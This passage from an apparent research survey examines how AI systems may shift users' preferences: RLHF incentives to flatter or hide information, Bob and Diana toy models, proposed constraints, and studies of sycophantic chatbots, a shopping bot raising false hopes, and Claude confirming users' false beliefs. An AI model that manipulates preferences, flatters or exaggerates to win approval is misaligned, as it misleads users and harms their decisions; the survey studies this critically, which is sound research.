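In both states she prefers that the system do nothing. But over three steps, doing nothing earns a real-time reward of only 15, while acting twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25, or 45. The final objective is even worse, because the system can leave her alone for two steps and act on the last, so that she scores the whole period from the altered state, at 25 + 25 + 20, or 70.

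The altered state adds 20 to every score, which could be scale recalibration. If so, the system has not benefited her and has only made her rate more generously by the time she is asked. A hedonist could object that she may really be happier in the altered state, in which case the extra 20 points are a benefit. The scores are the same on both readings. Carroll and colleagues side with the person, who judges in both states that the system should have left her alone.

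### How far RLHF resembles the final-reward objective

Carroll and colleagues argue that RLHF resembles the final-reward objective, since people rate an answer after reading it. If the answer has changed how they evaluate things, their rating reflects the changed standards. Training may then reward a model for flattering readers, sounding authoritative or hiding information, all of which can win a reader's approval without improving the answer. This would explain why models trained this way often tell people what they want to hear.

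The resemblance depends on what counts as one step. Carroll and colleagues get it for a language model by treating every token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate step that may shift the rater's preferences, which they admit stretches the idea of preference change. They also have to assume that the rater returns to the same starting state before reading the next answer. If a step is a whole reply instead, the same training looks more like a short-sighted objective that scores only the next step.

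The rater is also often not the user. Training then gives the model an incentive to influence paid raters, but it may or may not influence users in the same way. Developers also pool ratings from many people in many moods, so the trained reward may not match anyone's actual preference state. Carroll and colleagues expect this pooled reward to encourage influence anyway, because nothing ensures that it balances people's conflicting preferences correctly.

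The argument therefore identifies an incentive but doesn't measure how much RLHF changes anyone's preferences. The comparison would fit better if users rated whole conversations, and better still if they did so after seeing the consequences, as in the simulated training of Liang and colleagues.

### One set of numbers, two stories

Carroll and colleagues use a second example, with exactly the same numbers as Bob's, to challenge the idea that a designer should never trust the later preference state. Bob's case seems to support that idea because it looks like plain corruption. In the second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone, which she scores at 10, or nudge her to exercise, which she scores at −100. If it nudges her, she becomes energised and then scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

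Many people would trust natural Bob over influenced Bob, and energised Diana over tired Diana. A rule that uses only the states, actions, transitions and scores cannot produce both judgements, because these are identical in the two cases. Following the final objective means converting Bob and getting Diana off the sofa, while following the initial objective means leaving both of them alone.

One could object that the model omits whatever makes the cases different, and that a better model would include it. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on this omission, but doubt that designers could measure everything relevant in a system with many uses. They also think Diana's case is less clear than it looks, since she may have good reason to want an evening's peace.

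The reply still points to other evidence that people can check: whether the conspiracy theories are true, whether exercise is improving Diana's health and whether she asked for a trainer in the first place. So the argument shows only that people can't choose a trustworthy preference state from its ratings alone. They may still be able to choose one with other evidence. Sen and Nussbaum similarly used nourishment and safety to judge whether a contented person was doing well.

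### Requiring every preference state to agree

A designer who doesn't want to choose between preference states could require them to agree. Under the test that Carroll and colleagues propose, a policy π is acceptable only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the total score that a person in preference state θ expects to give, and a state is reachable if some policy could bring it about. If several policies pass, the designer discards any that another passing policy beats for one state without doing worse for the rest.

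The philosopher Richard Pettigrew had proposed a similar standard for nudges, under which people should agree both before and after a nudge that it is good for them. This is stricter than the standard that Paul and Sunstein discuss, which relies on people's judgment afterwards.

The test protects Bob because natural Bob objects to every conspiracy theory. For the same reason, it never allows the trainer to nudge Diana. In both cases, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. The test would also rule out moving Elster's farm labourer to the city, even if he would learn to prefer living there. It prevents discovery as well as corruption whenever people initially oppose what they would discover.

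Adding preference states can only make the test harder to pass, so the test allows a system to do less when it has more ways of changing people. Suppose that a trainer could also turn Diana into someone who despises exercise. That possible Diana's objection would be enough to rule out a gentle reminder to stretch, even if the trainer doesn't intend to change her this way.

Some policies pass the test. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Stuck Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so an assistant may encourage either career. This is sensible help for someone stuck on a decision, but the test doesn't show which career is better. Ruth's assistant might also pass if she would otherwise have taken neither job. But her complaint, if she has one, is that it steered her towards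 the insurer instead of the school, and a comparison with inaction doesn't address that.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the test of unanimous agreement would often recommend doing nothing. They think AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should limit how they do so. Their model separates beliefs about the world, bₜ, from preferences, θₜ, which it divides into layers from momentary wants to lasting values. The AI system tries to raise its estimate of the person's well-being, using only policies that meet five constraints.

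One constraint, reflective endorsement, makes later approval a condition of good service:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preference state at the end, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. D measures the person's dissatisfaction in retrospect, and it is high if she would now prefer some readily available change to what happened.

Kanwal and Tran don't specify a formula for D. For Bob, we can try defining D as the gap between the score final Bob gives to what happened and the score he gives to the best available alternative.

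| What the system does over three steps | Final Bob's score | His best available score | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone throughout | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Influences him at every step | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Influences him only at the last step | −100 | 300 | 400 |

Bob satisfies the constraint perfectly if the system never converts him or converts him immediately. He violates it only if the system converts him late, because he then resents the time he spent without conspiracy theories. A fully adapted user has no dissatisfaction to measure, so she satisfies the constraint however small ε is. Under Williams's principle, her endorsement would not count if the system had produced it, but this constraint doesn't depend on where an endorsement came from.

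Kanwal and Tran supplement endorsement with a constraint on beliefs, which forbids a system to increase the expected factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Assuming the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob breaks this rule, while nudging Diana to exercise does not. Because the model separates beliefs from preferences, it can distinguish these two cases, which had identical scores.

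However, the constraint only forbids making a person more mistaken about the facts. If Ruth had no idea how long the commute was, the constraint allows her assistant's silence about it, because the silence left her no more mistaken than before. The constraint also doesn't apply if she comes to dislike teaching while knowing exactly what teachers do and earn.

Another constraint limits influence. The designer picks a baseline policy π₀, such as minimal intervention, and compares the person's expected preferences under it with those under the actual policy π:

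gap at step t = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where d is a measure of distance. Both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps must stay below set limits. If natural Bob counts as 0 and influenced Bob as 1, converting him at the first step and keeping him converted produces a gap of 1 after each of the three steps, and any per-step limit below 1 forbids it. The same limit would also keep Diana on the sofa unless the designer chose a different baseline for her. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for an educational system. They also accept that minimal intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose present course involves addiction or discrimination.

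As written, the limit applies to an average, so a policy that gave Bob a 10% chance of complete conversion would have an expected gap of only 0.1. A designer could fix this by limiting the change in each possible course of events. A harder problem is that the constraint measures the system's influence rather than the quality of the person's later judgment. Suppose Ruth would have taken the insurance job even without an assistant and got used to it in the same way. The gap is then zero, but her approval after a year is no better evidence than if the assistant had talked her into the job.

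The constraint on inner coherence limits the total conflict between a person's layers of preference. An abrupt conversion could violate it, because wants that clash with values for a while add to that total. But resignation can remove conflict. A worker who hopes for a promotion she can't get has conflicting preferences, and they fit together better once she gives up hoping.

The remaining constraint, empowerment, is the most promising for someone in Ruth's position. A system that is unsure what a person wants should keep her options open and avoid narrowing what she could come to value. An assistant that did this might have helped Ruth ask the school to hold its post for a term, which would have given her a real chance to leave the insurer. If she had then stayed, her choice would have been better evidence than her saying she was content.

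Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this constraint, which weakens as the system becomes more certain of what a person wants. A user whose preferences have fully adapted gives consistent answers, so a system that learns from those answers could become confident enough to stop protecting her options. The constraint can also conflict with reflective endorsement, since Gilbert and Ebert's students were less satisfied when they could change their minds.

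Together, the constraints would stop the system from converting Bob, and they could restrain an assistant that soothed away its users' complaints. They don't cover people who adapt without false beliefs or unusual influence. A designer could cover more of these cases by also requiring approval from earlier preference states, but that would bring back the problem of the labourer who can't approve of the city until he has lived there. Kanwal and Tran present the model as a sketch, with its measures, limits and baselines still to be chosen.

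### Von Weizsäcker on improvements that don't run in circles

Welfare economics traditionally judges an economy by how well it satisfies fixed preferences. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares judging an economy by wants it has changed to measuring a table with a rod whose length changes with the table. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he argues that economists can still measure progress if preferences change in a particular way.

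He calls preferences adaptive if they lean towards the status quo. Suppose someone accustomed to x prefers y to x. She would then also prefer y to x if she were accustomed to y. Fixed preferences meet this condition as a special case.

Suppose that a woman's basic ratings of London, Paris and Rome are 5, 6 and 9, and that she adds 2 points for whichever city she is used to.

| | London | Paris | Rome |
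|---|---|---|---|
| Used to London | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Used to Paris | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Used to Rome | 5 | 6 | 11 |

A move counts as an improvement if she prefers the new city by the preferences she has when she moves. She would move from London or Paris to Rome, and she would never move back. An improvement has to outweigh her attachment to the city she is leaving, so the new city's basic rating must be more than 2 points higher. Because each improvement raises the basic rating, a series of them can't bring her back to where she began.

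Someone who tires of places could keep moving back and forth between the same two cities. If she subtracts 2 points from her rating of the city she is used to, then in London she rates London at 3 and Paris at 6, so she moves. In Paris she rates Paris at 4 and London at 5, so she moves back if those are her only options. Each move is an improvement by her ratings at the time, but she ends up where she started, like Elster's traveller who always prefers the city he isn't in.

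Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, proves that adaptive preferences rule out such circles under certain conditions. People must always want more, their preferences must vary continuously with the quantities they consume, and a further technical condition, regularity, must hold. The conditions matter because many important choices are between a few separate options. Take three jobs, A, B and C, and a worker whose rankings depend on which job she is used to:

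| Used to | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

These rankings fit his definition of adaptive preferences. She prefers B to A both while she is used to A and once she is used to B. The same holds for her moves from B to C and from C to A. Yet after three improvements she is back at A. His theorem doesn't apply to her, because she can't take a job that is slightly more like B and slightly less like A.

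If no series of improvements leads back to where it started, von Weizsäcker shows that there can be a single scale V, on which y ranks above x if a person can get from x to y by a series of improvements. This would let economists speak of progress without assuming that anyone's preferences stay fixed. But he also has to assume that what a person buys in the long run on a given budget doesn't depend on her initial preferences. The woman in the example violates this assumption if Rome is too expensive, since she will stay in London if she starts in London and in Paris if she starts in Paris. Von Weizsäcker accepts that such a person may end up with something better than the nearby options but worse than a distant one. Ruth may be in the same position if she would have settled into either job.

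A series of improvements that never circles back can still end somewhere that a person would have refused at the start. The worker used to job A ranks C last, but two improvements take her there. Von Weizsäcker deals with this by adding the Improvement Axiom, under which people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even though they know their preferences will change along the way. The case of Alice, whose assistant soothes her into eating badly, gives us reason to doubt the axiom. She might see each step as an improvement and still have turned down the whole series had it been described to her at the start.

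Von Weizsäcker also puts more trust in later approval than his own theory supports. He describes projects that most citizens reject beforehand but accept afterwards, and he treats their later agreement as a sign that the project was an improvement. Suppose a government moves people from Paris to London against their will. Beforehand they rate Paris at 8 and London at 5. Once they are used to London, they rate it at 7 and Paris at 6, and they agree that the move was a good idea. People moved from London to Paris would come to approve of their move as well. A Londoner's wish to live in Rome is better evidence, because she has it despite her attachment to London and before she could grow attached to Rome, although she may be wrong about what Rome is like.

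## Trials and usage records of AI systems

Studies of AI advice usually question people within minutes, days or weeks of the conversation, but preferences can take longer to adapt. If a government moved people from Paris to London, for example, they would need time there before they came to approve of the move. An official who questioned them on arrival would learn nothing about adaptation, however many of them she asked.

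To detect adaptation, researchers have to ask people about an outcome they are living with, then ask again once they have had time to get used to it. They also need a way to judge the outcome that doesn't rely on their subjects' approval, such as a comparison with similar people who ended up with something else. Recent studies of AI advice do some of this, and suggest several reasons why people change their minds about the advice.

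### Finding out whether the advice was true

Someone may think less of a piece of advice because she finds out that it was false. Liang and colleagues built a training method around such discoveries, which they call hindsight simulation. For their shopping chatbot, it works as follows:

1. A language model plays a customer with a particular requirement. She asks the chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see.
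2. The customer weighs up the options and buys one product or none.
3. A world model, which is a language model that predicts what happens next, supplies the outcome, such as whether the television she bought has 8K resolution.
4. Knowing this, the customer compares the service she received with a second service and says which she prefers.
5. The researchers use 10,000 of these comparisons to train the chatbot towards the answers that customers preferred.

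Training on immediate ratings leaves out the third step, so the chatbot can gain by raising false hopes. In hindsight simulation, the world model can predict what a product will be like without seeing what the chatbot said about it. The chatbot then gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the world model's predictions are sometimes wrong.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the chatbot on 200 real people, 100 for each version. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. Participants then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers counted a return as regret.

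| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the participant paid, so paying twice as much as necessary scored 0.5.

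People rated the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. Their first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done, but their first ratings of the chatbot trained with hindsight clearly did. How well early approval predicts a good outcome therefore depends partly on whether the adviser is honest.

The experiment shows the value of information, but it couldn't have detected adaptation, because the researchers assigned the requirements, participants learned the outcome within the same session, and nobody lived with the wrong television. A real buyer who had wanted 8K might decide after a month that 4K was sharp enough, as Gilbert and Ebert's students came to like posters they couldn't exchange. Her rating would then recover, but her true utility would stay at −1 because it depends on her original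 requirement.

This also limits what hindsight simulation can fix. If the simulated customer's preferences could change along with her information, training on her later ratings would resemble the final-reward objective, and the chatbot could raise its score by changing what she wanted.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people rate chatbot answers in everyday use and reconsider those ratings later. Their browser extension, BITE, detected when a user was asking a chatbot about one of nine practical topics, such as shopping, travel or homework, and prompted them to rate the answer. When the user later opened a similarly worded email on the same topic, BITE prompted them to say whether they would now rate the answer differently. Eight people used BITE for two weeks and produced 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the two ratings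 in a pair.

| Quality of the answer | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Most of the revisions were unfavourable, including those for harmfulness, where a higher rating is worse. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). With five qualities tested on eight people, one result that close to the usual threshold could well be due to chance, although the revisions all lean the same way.

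Participants' explanations mostly describe learning something new. One woman had told her colleagues about a workplace policy based on what the chatbot said, and then learned from one of them that the policy was no longer in force. Another participant raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after consulting several papers on the subject.

If people had mainly been adapting to the advice, their ratings should have risen, so adaptation clearly wasn't the dominant influence over two days. But 69% of the recorded use was homework, which people hand in and forget, and participants were rating the chatbot's answers rather than how their lives had gone since. The repeated surveys may also have lowered the ratings. One participant said they had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed her. Gebreegziabher and colleagues accept that they can't separate better judgment from changed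 expectations or from hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had predicted it.

### Following advice and feeling better

Two days is rarely long enough to learn whether advice about a career or a relationship was good. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed up with participants after two to three weeks. They recruited 2,302 people in Britain to talk to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies and interests.

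At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People followed career advice least often of the three kinds, but about 65% still did. An AI grader scored how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Gilbert and Ebert's experiments suggest that people grow fonder of what they can't undo, so those who followed irreversible advice may approve of it later partly because they can't reverse it.

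People who followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't followed it, and their well-being had improved more. But people who followed advice about hobbies also rated its benefit about a point higher than those who didn't, and their advantage in well-being was if anything larger (0.17 on the study's scale, against 0.11). Overall, people who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, and no different two to three weeks later. A developer who looked only at users who followed the advice might conclude that it had served them, and would miss these comparisons with the hobby group.

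The extra point therefore seems to have little to do with solving a personal problem. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Those who followed the advice may also have come to like it because they had chosen to act on it, as people did with art prints and holidays in the free-choice experiments. The wording of the question, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", probably contributed too, since someone who had followed none could hardly give a high score.

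Without the hobby group, nobody would have known to look for these explanations. But the hobby group also talked to GPT-4o, and most of them followed its suggestions, so the trial can't show how people would have fared without an AI. The lack of a lasting gain in well-being also doesn't show that the advice was poor, since someone who followed it and applied for a better job might still be waiting for an interview. Participants were asked whether the advice had made them feel better only at the follow-up, so the trial can't show whether their answers would have changed over time.

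The trial in *Tailored to you* was shorter, but its participants were asked directly about regret. On five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot had access to their earlier conversations, another's had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, and the third's had no information about them. Afterwards, the three groups didn't differ significantly in how much they regretted the information they had shared and their decisions during the study. This is mildly reassuring about personalisation, but it doesn't show whether people would later regret what they did in their relationships. It also can't show how much regret chatbots cause in general, because everyone used one.

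### Getting used to the adviser

Five days may be too short for people to adapt to an outcome, but they can start getting used to an adviser in that time. In all three groups of that trial, people's ratings of the chatbot's usefulness and competence rose by about 0.14 points a session. The third group's chatbot kept no information from previous days, so the rise in that group can't have come from the chatbot learning about its users. The participants may have become better at using it, which would be a form of discovery, or they may have grown fonder of it through familiarity. They didn't rate its answers as any more appropriate by the end, which is slight evidence against the idea that they were getting better answers. The topics also changed daily, so some of the rise may have come from later topics that suited a chatbot.

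People's standards shifted over the same five days, which they had spent confiding in a chatbot. By the end, they found it more acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot, by 0.47 points, and to tell one intimate things, by 0.74 points. They may have learned that confiding in a chatbot was harmless or useful, or they may have adapted to a practice the researchers had chosen for them. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the trial can't establish that the conversations caused the change.

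Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to one of three chatbots or to a group without a chatbot for three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot agreed with users and supported their views, the neutral one offered several perspectives, and the challenging one questioned their reasoning. Chatbot users had twelve conversations, mostly about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

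Users consistently rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than the other two and said they were more likely to act on its advice. Their ratings of its helpfulness didn't rise over the three weeks, whereas usefulness ratings rose in *Tailored to you*, so people don't always think more highly of a chatbot the longer they use it. Only users' feeling of being understood grew, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

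Sycophancy also seemed to make people slightly less satisfied with their social interactions. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one, although they spent as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that understands people effortlessly raises the standard by which they judge their friends. In support of this, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt nearly as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and the narrower gap between the two statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

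The researchers also tested another possible explanation, that the chatbot turned users against their friends by taking the users' side in quarrels. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation didn't make users blame the other person more, though repeated conversations might.

If the researchers are right that people's standard has risen, the friendships may be as good as before and only the ratings have changed, as in scale recalibration. But people may also enjoy their friends' company less, which a hedonist would count as a loss. The satisfaction ratings alone can't distinguish these possibilities. They do show that using an AI can change how people rate parts of their lives that didn't directly involve the AI. If Ruth's assistant had flattered her every week, she might have become less satisfied with talking things over with her sister, even if her sister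 hadn't changed.

A developer who relied on approval would still choose the sycophantic chatbot. When 500 other people tried all three, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say theirs gave the most useful advice.

Over the three weeks of Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people changed how they felt about a chatbot and about their friends. The study was too short to show whether people who ended a friendship after a chatbot encouraged them to would be glad of it a year later. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether these effects would grow or level off over months or years.

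### Regret and continued belief among Claude's users

In a trial, researchers decide how often people talk to an AI and, for the most part, what they talk about. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied about 1.5 million conversations that people chose to have with the AI assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They searched for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that Claude might lead someone to a false belief, make her moral judgments for her, or take over a personal decision such as what to write to a partner.

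One Claude model filtered out conversations where the problem was very unlikely to arise, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model rated the severity of the problem in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and looked for signs that users had adopted false beliefs or acted against their own values. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of similar conversations. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, though this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

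Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, which develops Claude, estimates that they occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions. Signs that users had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in a sample of 1.5 million), and signs that they had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% (about 270).

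People in the second group had often sent partners, relatives or romantic interests messages that Claude had written or coached. Many of them regretted it, sometimes instantly, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But most people who acted on false beliefs that Claude had supported kept believing them. Some had ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or prepared public announcements because of a conspiracy that didn't exist.

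The regret doesn't show how often messages written by Claude go wrong, because regret was one of the signs the model used to find these cases. Suppose 1,000 people send such a message, 100 of them regret it, and 30 of those return to the conversation to say so. A search for regret would find only those 30, so every sender it found would be unhappy, even though 90% of all senders were satisfied.

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than rated conversations in general. The share was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or made moral judgments that weren't their own, partly because users' regret was again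 one of the signs used to identify these conversations. It was above average where users had adopted false beliefs.

Anthropic points out that people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and that they probably leave them more often after conversations that went very well or very badly. The researchers also couldn't compare each rating with the one the same user would have given a more careful answer. But if misled users do approve more often than others, a thumbs up is evidence that the user was misled. Suppose that 80% of accurately informed users and 85% of misled users give a thumbs up. The likelihood ratio is then 80/85, or 0.94, so a thumbs up makes it slightly less likely that the user was accurately informed.

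Ratings like these can shape later models through RLHF. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would favour, on 360 invented conversations designed to lead Claude to take over a user's judgment. They generated 32 answers to each and had the preference model choose from larger and larger sets. Although the developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, Claude took over the user's judgment about as often in the answers it chose as in the others. The preference model did not favour such answers, whereas users apparently did. Training directly on thumbs up might reinforce the users' preference.

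### False beliefs and changed preferences

The conversation led the people who went on believing in conspiracies to approve of what had happened to them. In most cases, this is better described as false belief than as an adaptive preference.

Suppose Tom wrongly suspects that his wife is reporting on him to the police. Claude tells him the evidence is conclusive, and he leaves her. A month later he says leaving was the right decision. He still wants a wife he can trust, as he did before he talked to Claude, so his preferences have not changed. He approves of leaving because he believes something false, which phone records or a frank conversation could expose. If he found out that she had never spoken to the police, he would probably regret leaving her by the standards he has always had.

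Suppose that Tom leaves for some other reason and his wife refuses to take him back. He gradually comes to think that marriage is overrated. This would be an adaptive preference. As with Ruth's loss of interest in teaching, no document could show that he is wrong.

A developer could use hindsight simulation to discourage Claude from confirming Tom's suspicion, if the simulated outcome revealed his wife's innocence. But the simulation would not help with his disenchantment with marriage, because there is no further fact for it to reveal.

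Real cases may involve both misinformation and motivated belief. Once Tom has left his wife, giving up his belief would mean admitting he threw away his marriage for nothing, so he has a motive to keep believing. Elster would call that wishful thinking. Claude also didn't necessarily plant the belief. Sharma and colleagues found that users commonly arrived with a suspicion, asked for confirmation and built on whatever they received. Their records suggest that misinformation started or strengthened many of these approvals, but can't show how much motivated belief helped sustain them.

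### Changes that take longer than a conversation

Even the finding that people kept believing applies only until the conversation ended. A user who saw through the story a week later might never tell Claude. If she did so in a new conversation, the researchers couldn't connect it with the old one, because they analysed each conversation separately. Likewise, someone who was pleased with a message on Friday but regretted it by Monday would count as satisfied unless she returned to the same conversation to say so.

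Slow changes in what people value are harder still to detect. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit her job who begins to put titles or pay above the creative fulfilment she really values. If she notices the change, she may complain, which a classifier can detect. But if she adopts the new priorities gradually over six months of conversations, her choices will match her values at every step and she will have nothing to complain about. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of distorted values in the 1.5 million conversations, but they warn against taking this as evidence that there were none. They compare gradual distortion to losing oneself in a relationship and recognising it only years later.

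The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year they covered, particularly after May 2025. But the researchers drew a fresh sample each month and didn't follow individual users, so the rise doesn't show that anyone's values or judgment changed. It could have come from new versions of Claude, a change in who leaves feedback, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

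The trials followed the same people over time, but not for long.

| Study | Time from first conversation to last question | What people judged | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Same session | An imaginary purchase | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings |
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | About two days per answer | A chatbot's answers | The same person's earlier rating |
| *Tailored to you* | Five days | A chatbot, and what they had shared with it | Chatbot without personal information |
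| Luettgau and colleagues | Two to three weeks | Advice and their own well-being | Conversation about hobbies |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | A chatbot and their social lives | Other chatbots, or none |

None of these researchers followed people for years after an AI had shaped a life decision and compared them with similar people who had decided without one. Anthropic calls for user interviews, analysis across several conversations and randomised trials. Any of these would help, but a trial would have to last long enough for people to settle into what they had chosen.

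A short follow-up can miss large changes in how people feel about an outcome. In Foster's study of women denied abortions, the largest change in the women's feelings came after the first week. Interviews that stopped after three weeks, as the longest of these AI trials did, would have ended before any of the women had lived with the outcome they were judging.

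## Study designs that separate adaptation from discovery

Following people for several years allows time for them to adapt to an outcome, but it doesn't show whether they have. If Ruth still approves of the insurance job in five years, she may have learned more about it or just got used to it. To tell which, researchers have to compare her verdict with something else, such as what she wanted beforehand or what people who took the other job say.

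### Writing down preferences and reasons beforehand

The cheapest design is an interview before the choice. The interviewer asks Ruth which job she prefers, what matters to her and what she expects each job to be like. Suppose she leans towards the school, cares most about having company and expects insurance work to be solitary. A year later, she says she prefers the insurer because she talks to claimants all day. The earlier interview shows that she already cared about company and was wrong about the job, so discovery explains her change of mind well. If she instead put a sense of mission first in the interview and puts pay first a year later, her priorities have changed, and the interview can't show why.

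The choice blindness experiments showed that people who have been given an outcome can fluently offer reasons that played no part in it. But if Ruth said before the choice that having company mattered most to her, she can't have invented that concern to justify the job.

But people can't list in advance everything they will come to care about. Ruth may find that she loves working out whether a claim is honest, which she had never tried. That could be a real discovery about what suits her, although it would look like a new preference. Her first answers may also have been adaptive. If an interviewer had asked Jayamma what she wanted before she started at the kiln, she might not have mentioned equal pay.

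Interviewers also need a way to sort the reasons people give later. The review by Helgesson and colleagues lists several ways people adapt to illness, including learning new skills, switching to new activities, changing their goals and becoming more stoical. A paralysed cyclist who takes up wheelchair aerobics still wants exercise and has found another way to get it. A stoical patient lets her happiness depend only on what she thinks she can achieve, which is close to resignation. The cyclist's approval deserves more weight because he is meeting a goal he had before his injury.

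### How much people change their answers anyway

A different answer a year later may not reflect any real change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions within about two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. People changed their answers to these about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

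The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight she gave each feature. They then checked whether her models from different sessions predicted the same choices.

| | Steady models | Shifting models |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unsteady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The researchers split people at the median on both measures, so about half had to count as unsteady on each measure however consistent everyone was. The groups still differed. People with steady answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. People whose answers and models were both unsteady kept changing the weight they gave to different features, perhaps because they were still forming a view or weren't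 paying much attention.

An AI trained on these choices would need to follow a considered change of view and ignore the effects of tiredness. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't separate the two, even when researchers collect them repeatedly, and that people also need to explain their reasons. Models that were each trained on one person's choices did worst for people who were unsteady on both measures, making wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often than for the steadiest group.

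None of the participants had to live with a decision about a kidney, so the study shows how much answers can vary without any adaptation to an outcome. Researchers can use repeated questions to allow for this. Suppose people reverse 18% of their answers within a single session, when they have hardly had time to change their minds, and 30% between interviews a year apart. If noise is constant and a share c of people really changed their minds, then

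30% = 18% × (1 − c) + 82% × c

which makes c about 19%. (The figure of 82% appears because noise makes some people who changed their minds repeat their old answer.) So about a fifth of people really changed, rather than the 30% who seemed to, but they could have done so through either discovery or adaptation.

### Asking the same question in randomly assigned groups

Random assignment can show what a group of people would have said after living with the other option. Researchers randomly give each person A or B, wait, and then ask everyone which of the two they prefer. An interview before the choice can't show what Ruth would have said after a year at the school.

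Suppose 80% of the people given A prefer A, and 75% of the people given B prefer B. A company that sold A and surveyed only its own customers would report 80% support for A, even though only 25% of the people given B would rather have had A.

If we assume that getting an option never turns anyone against it, there are three kinds of people. A share a prefers A whichever option they get, a share b prefers B whichever they get, and a share c prefers whatever they got. Then

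a + c = 80%

b + c = 75%

a + b + c = 100%

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives c = 55%, so a = 25% and b = 20%. A's 80% approval overstates its support, because 55 of those 80 points come from people who would have preferred B if they had been given it. Among people whose preference doesn't depend on the lot, A leads by only 25 to 20.

The assumption may be false, since some people are like Elster's traveller and want whatever they haven't got. But dropping it makes approval look like even weaker evidence. If 10% of people turn against whatever they get, 65% must prefer whatever they get to produce the same survey results. So 55% is the minimum share of people who prefer whatever they get, and the true share could be as high as 75%.

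Random assignment rules out the possibility that A is popular only because it attracted people who already liked it. Dropout weakens that protection, because if people who hate A stop answering, its approval will rise even though nobody has come to like it more.

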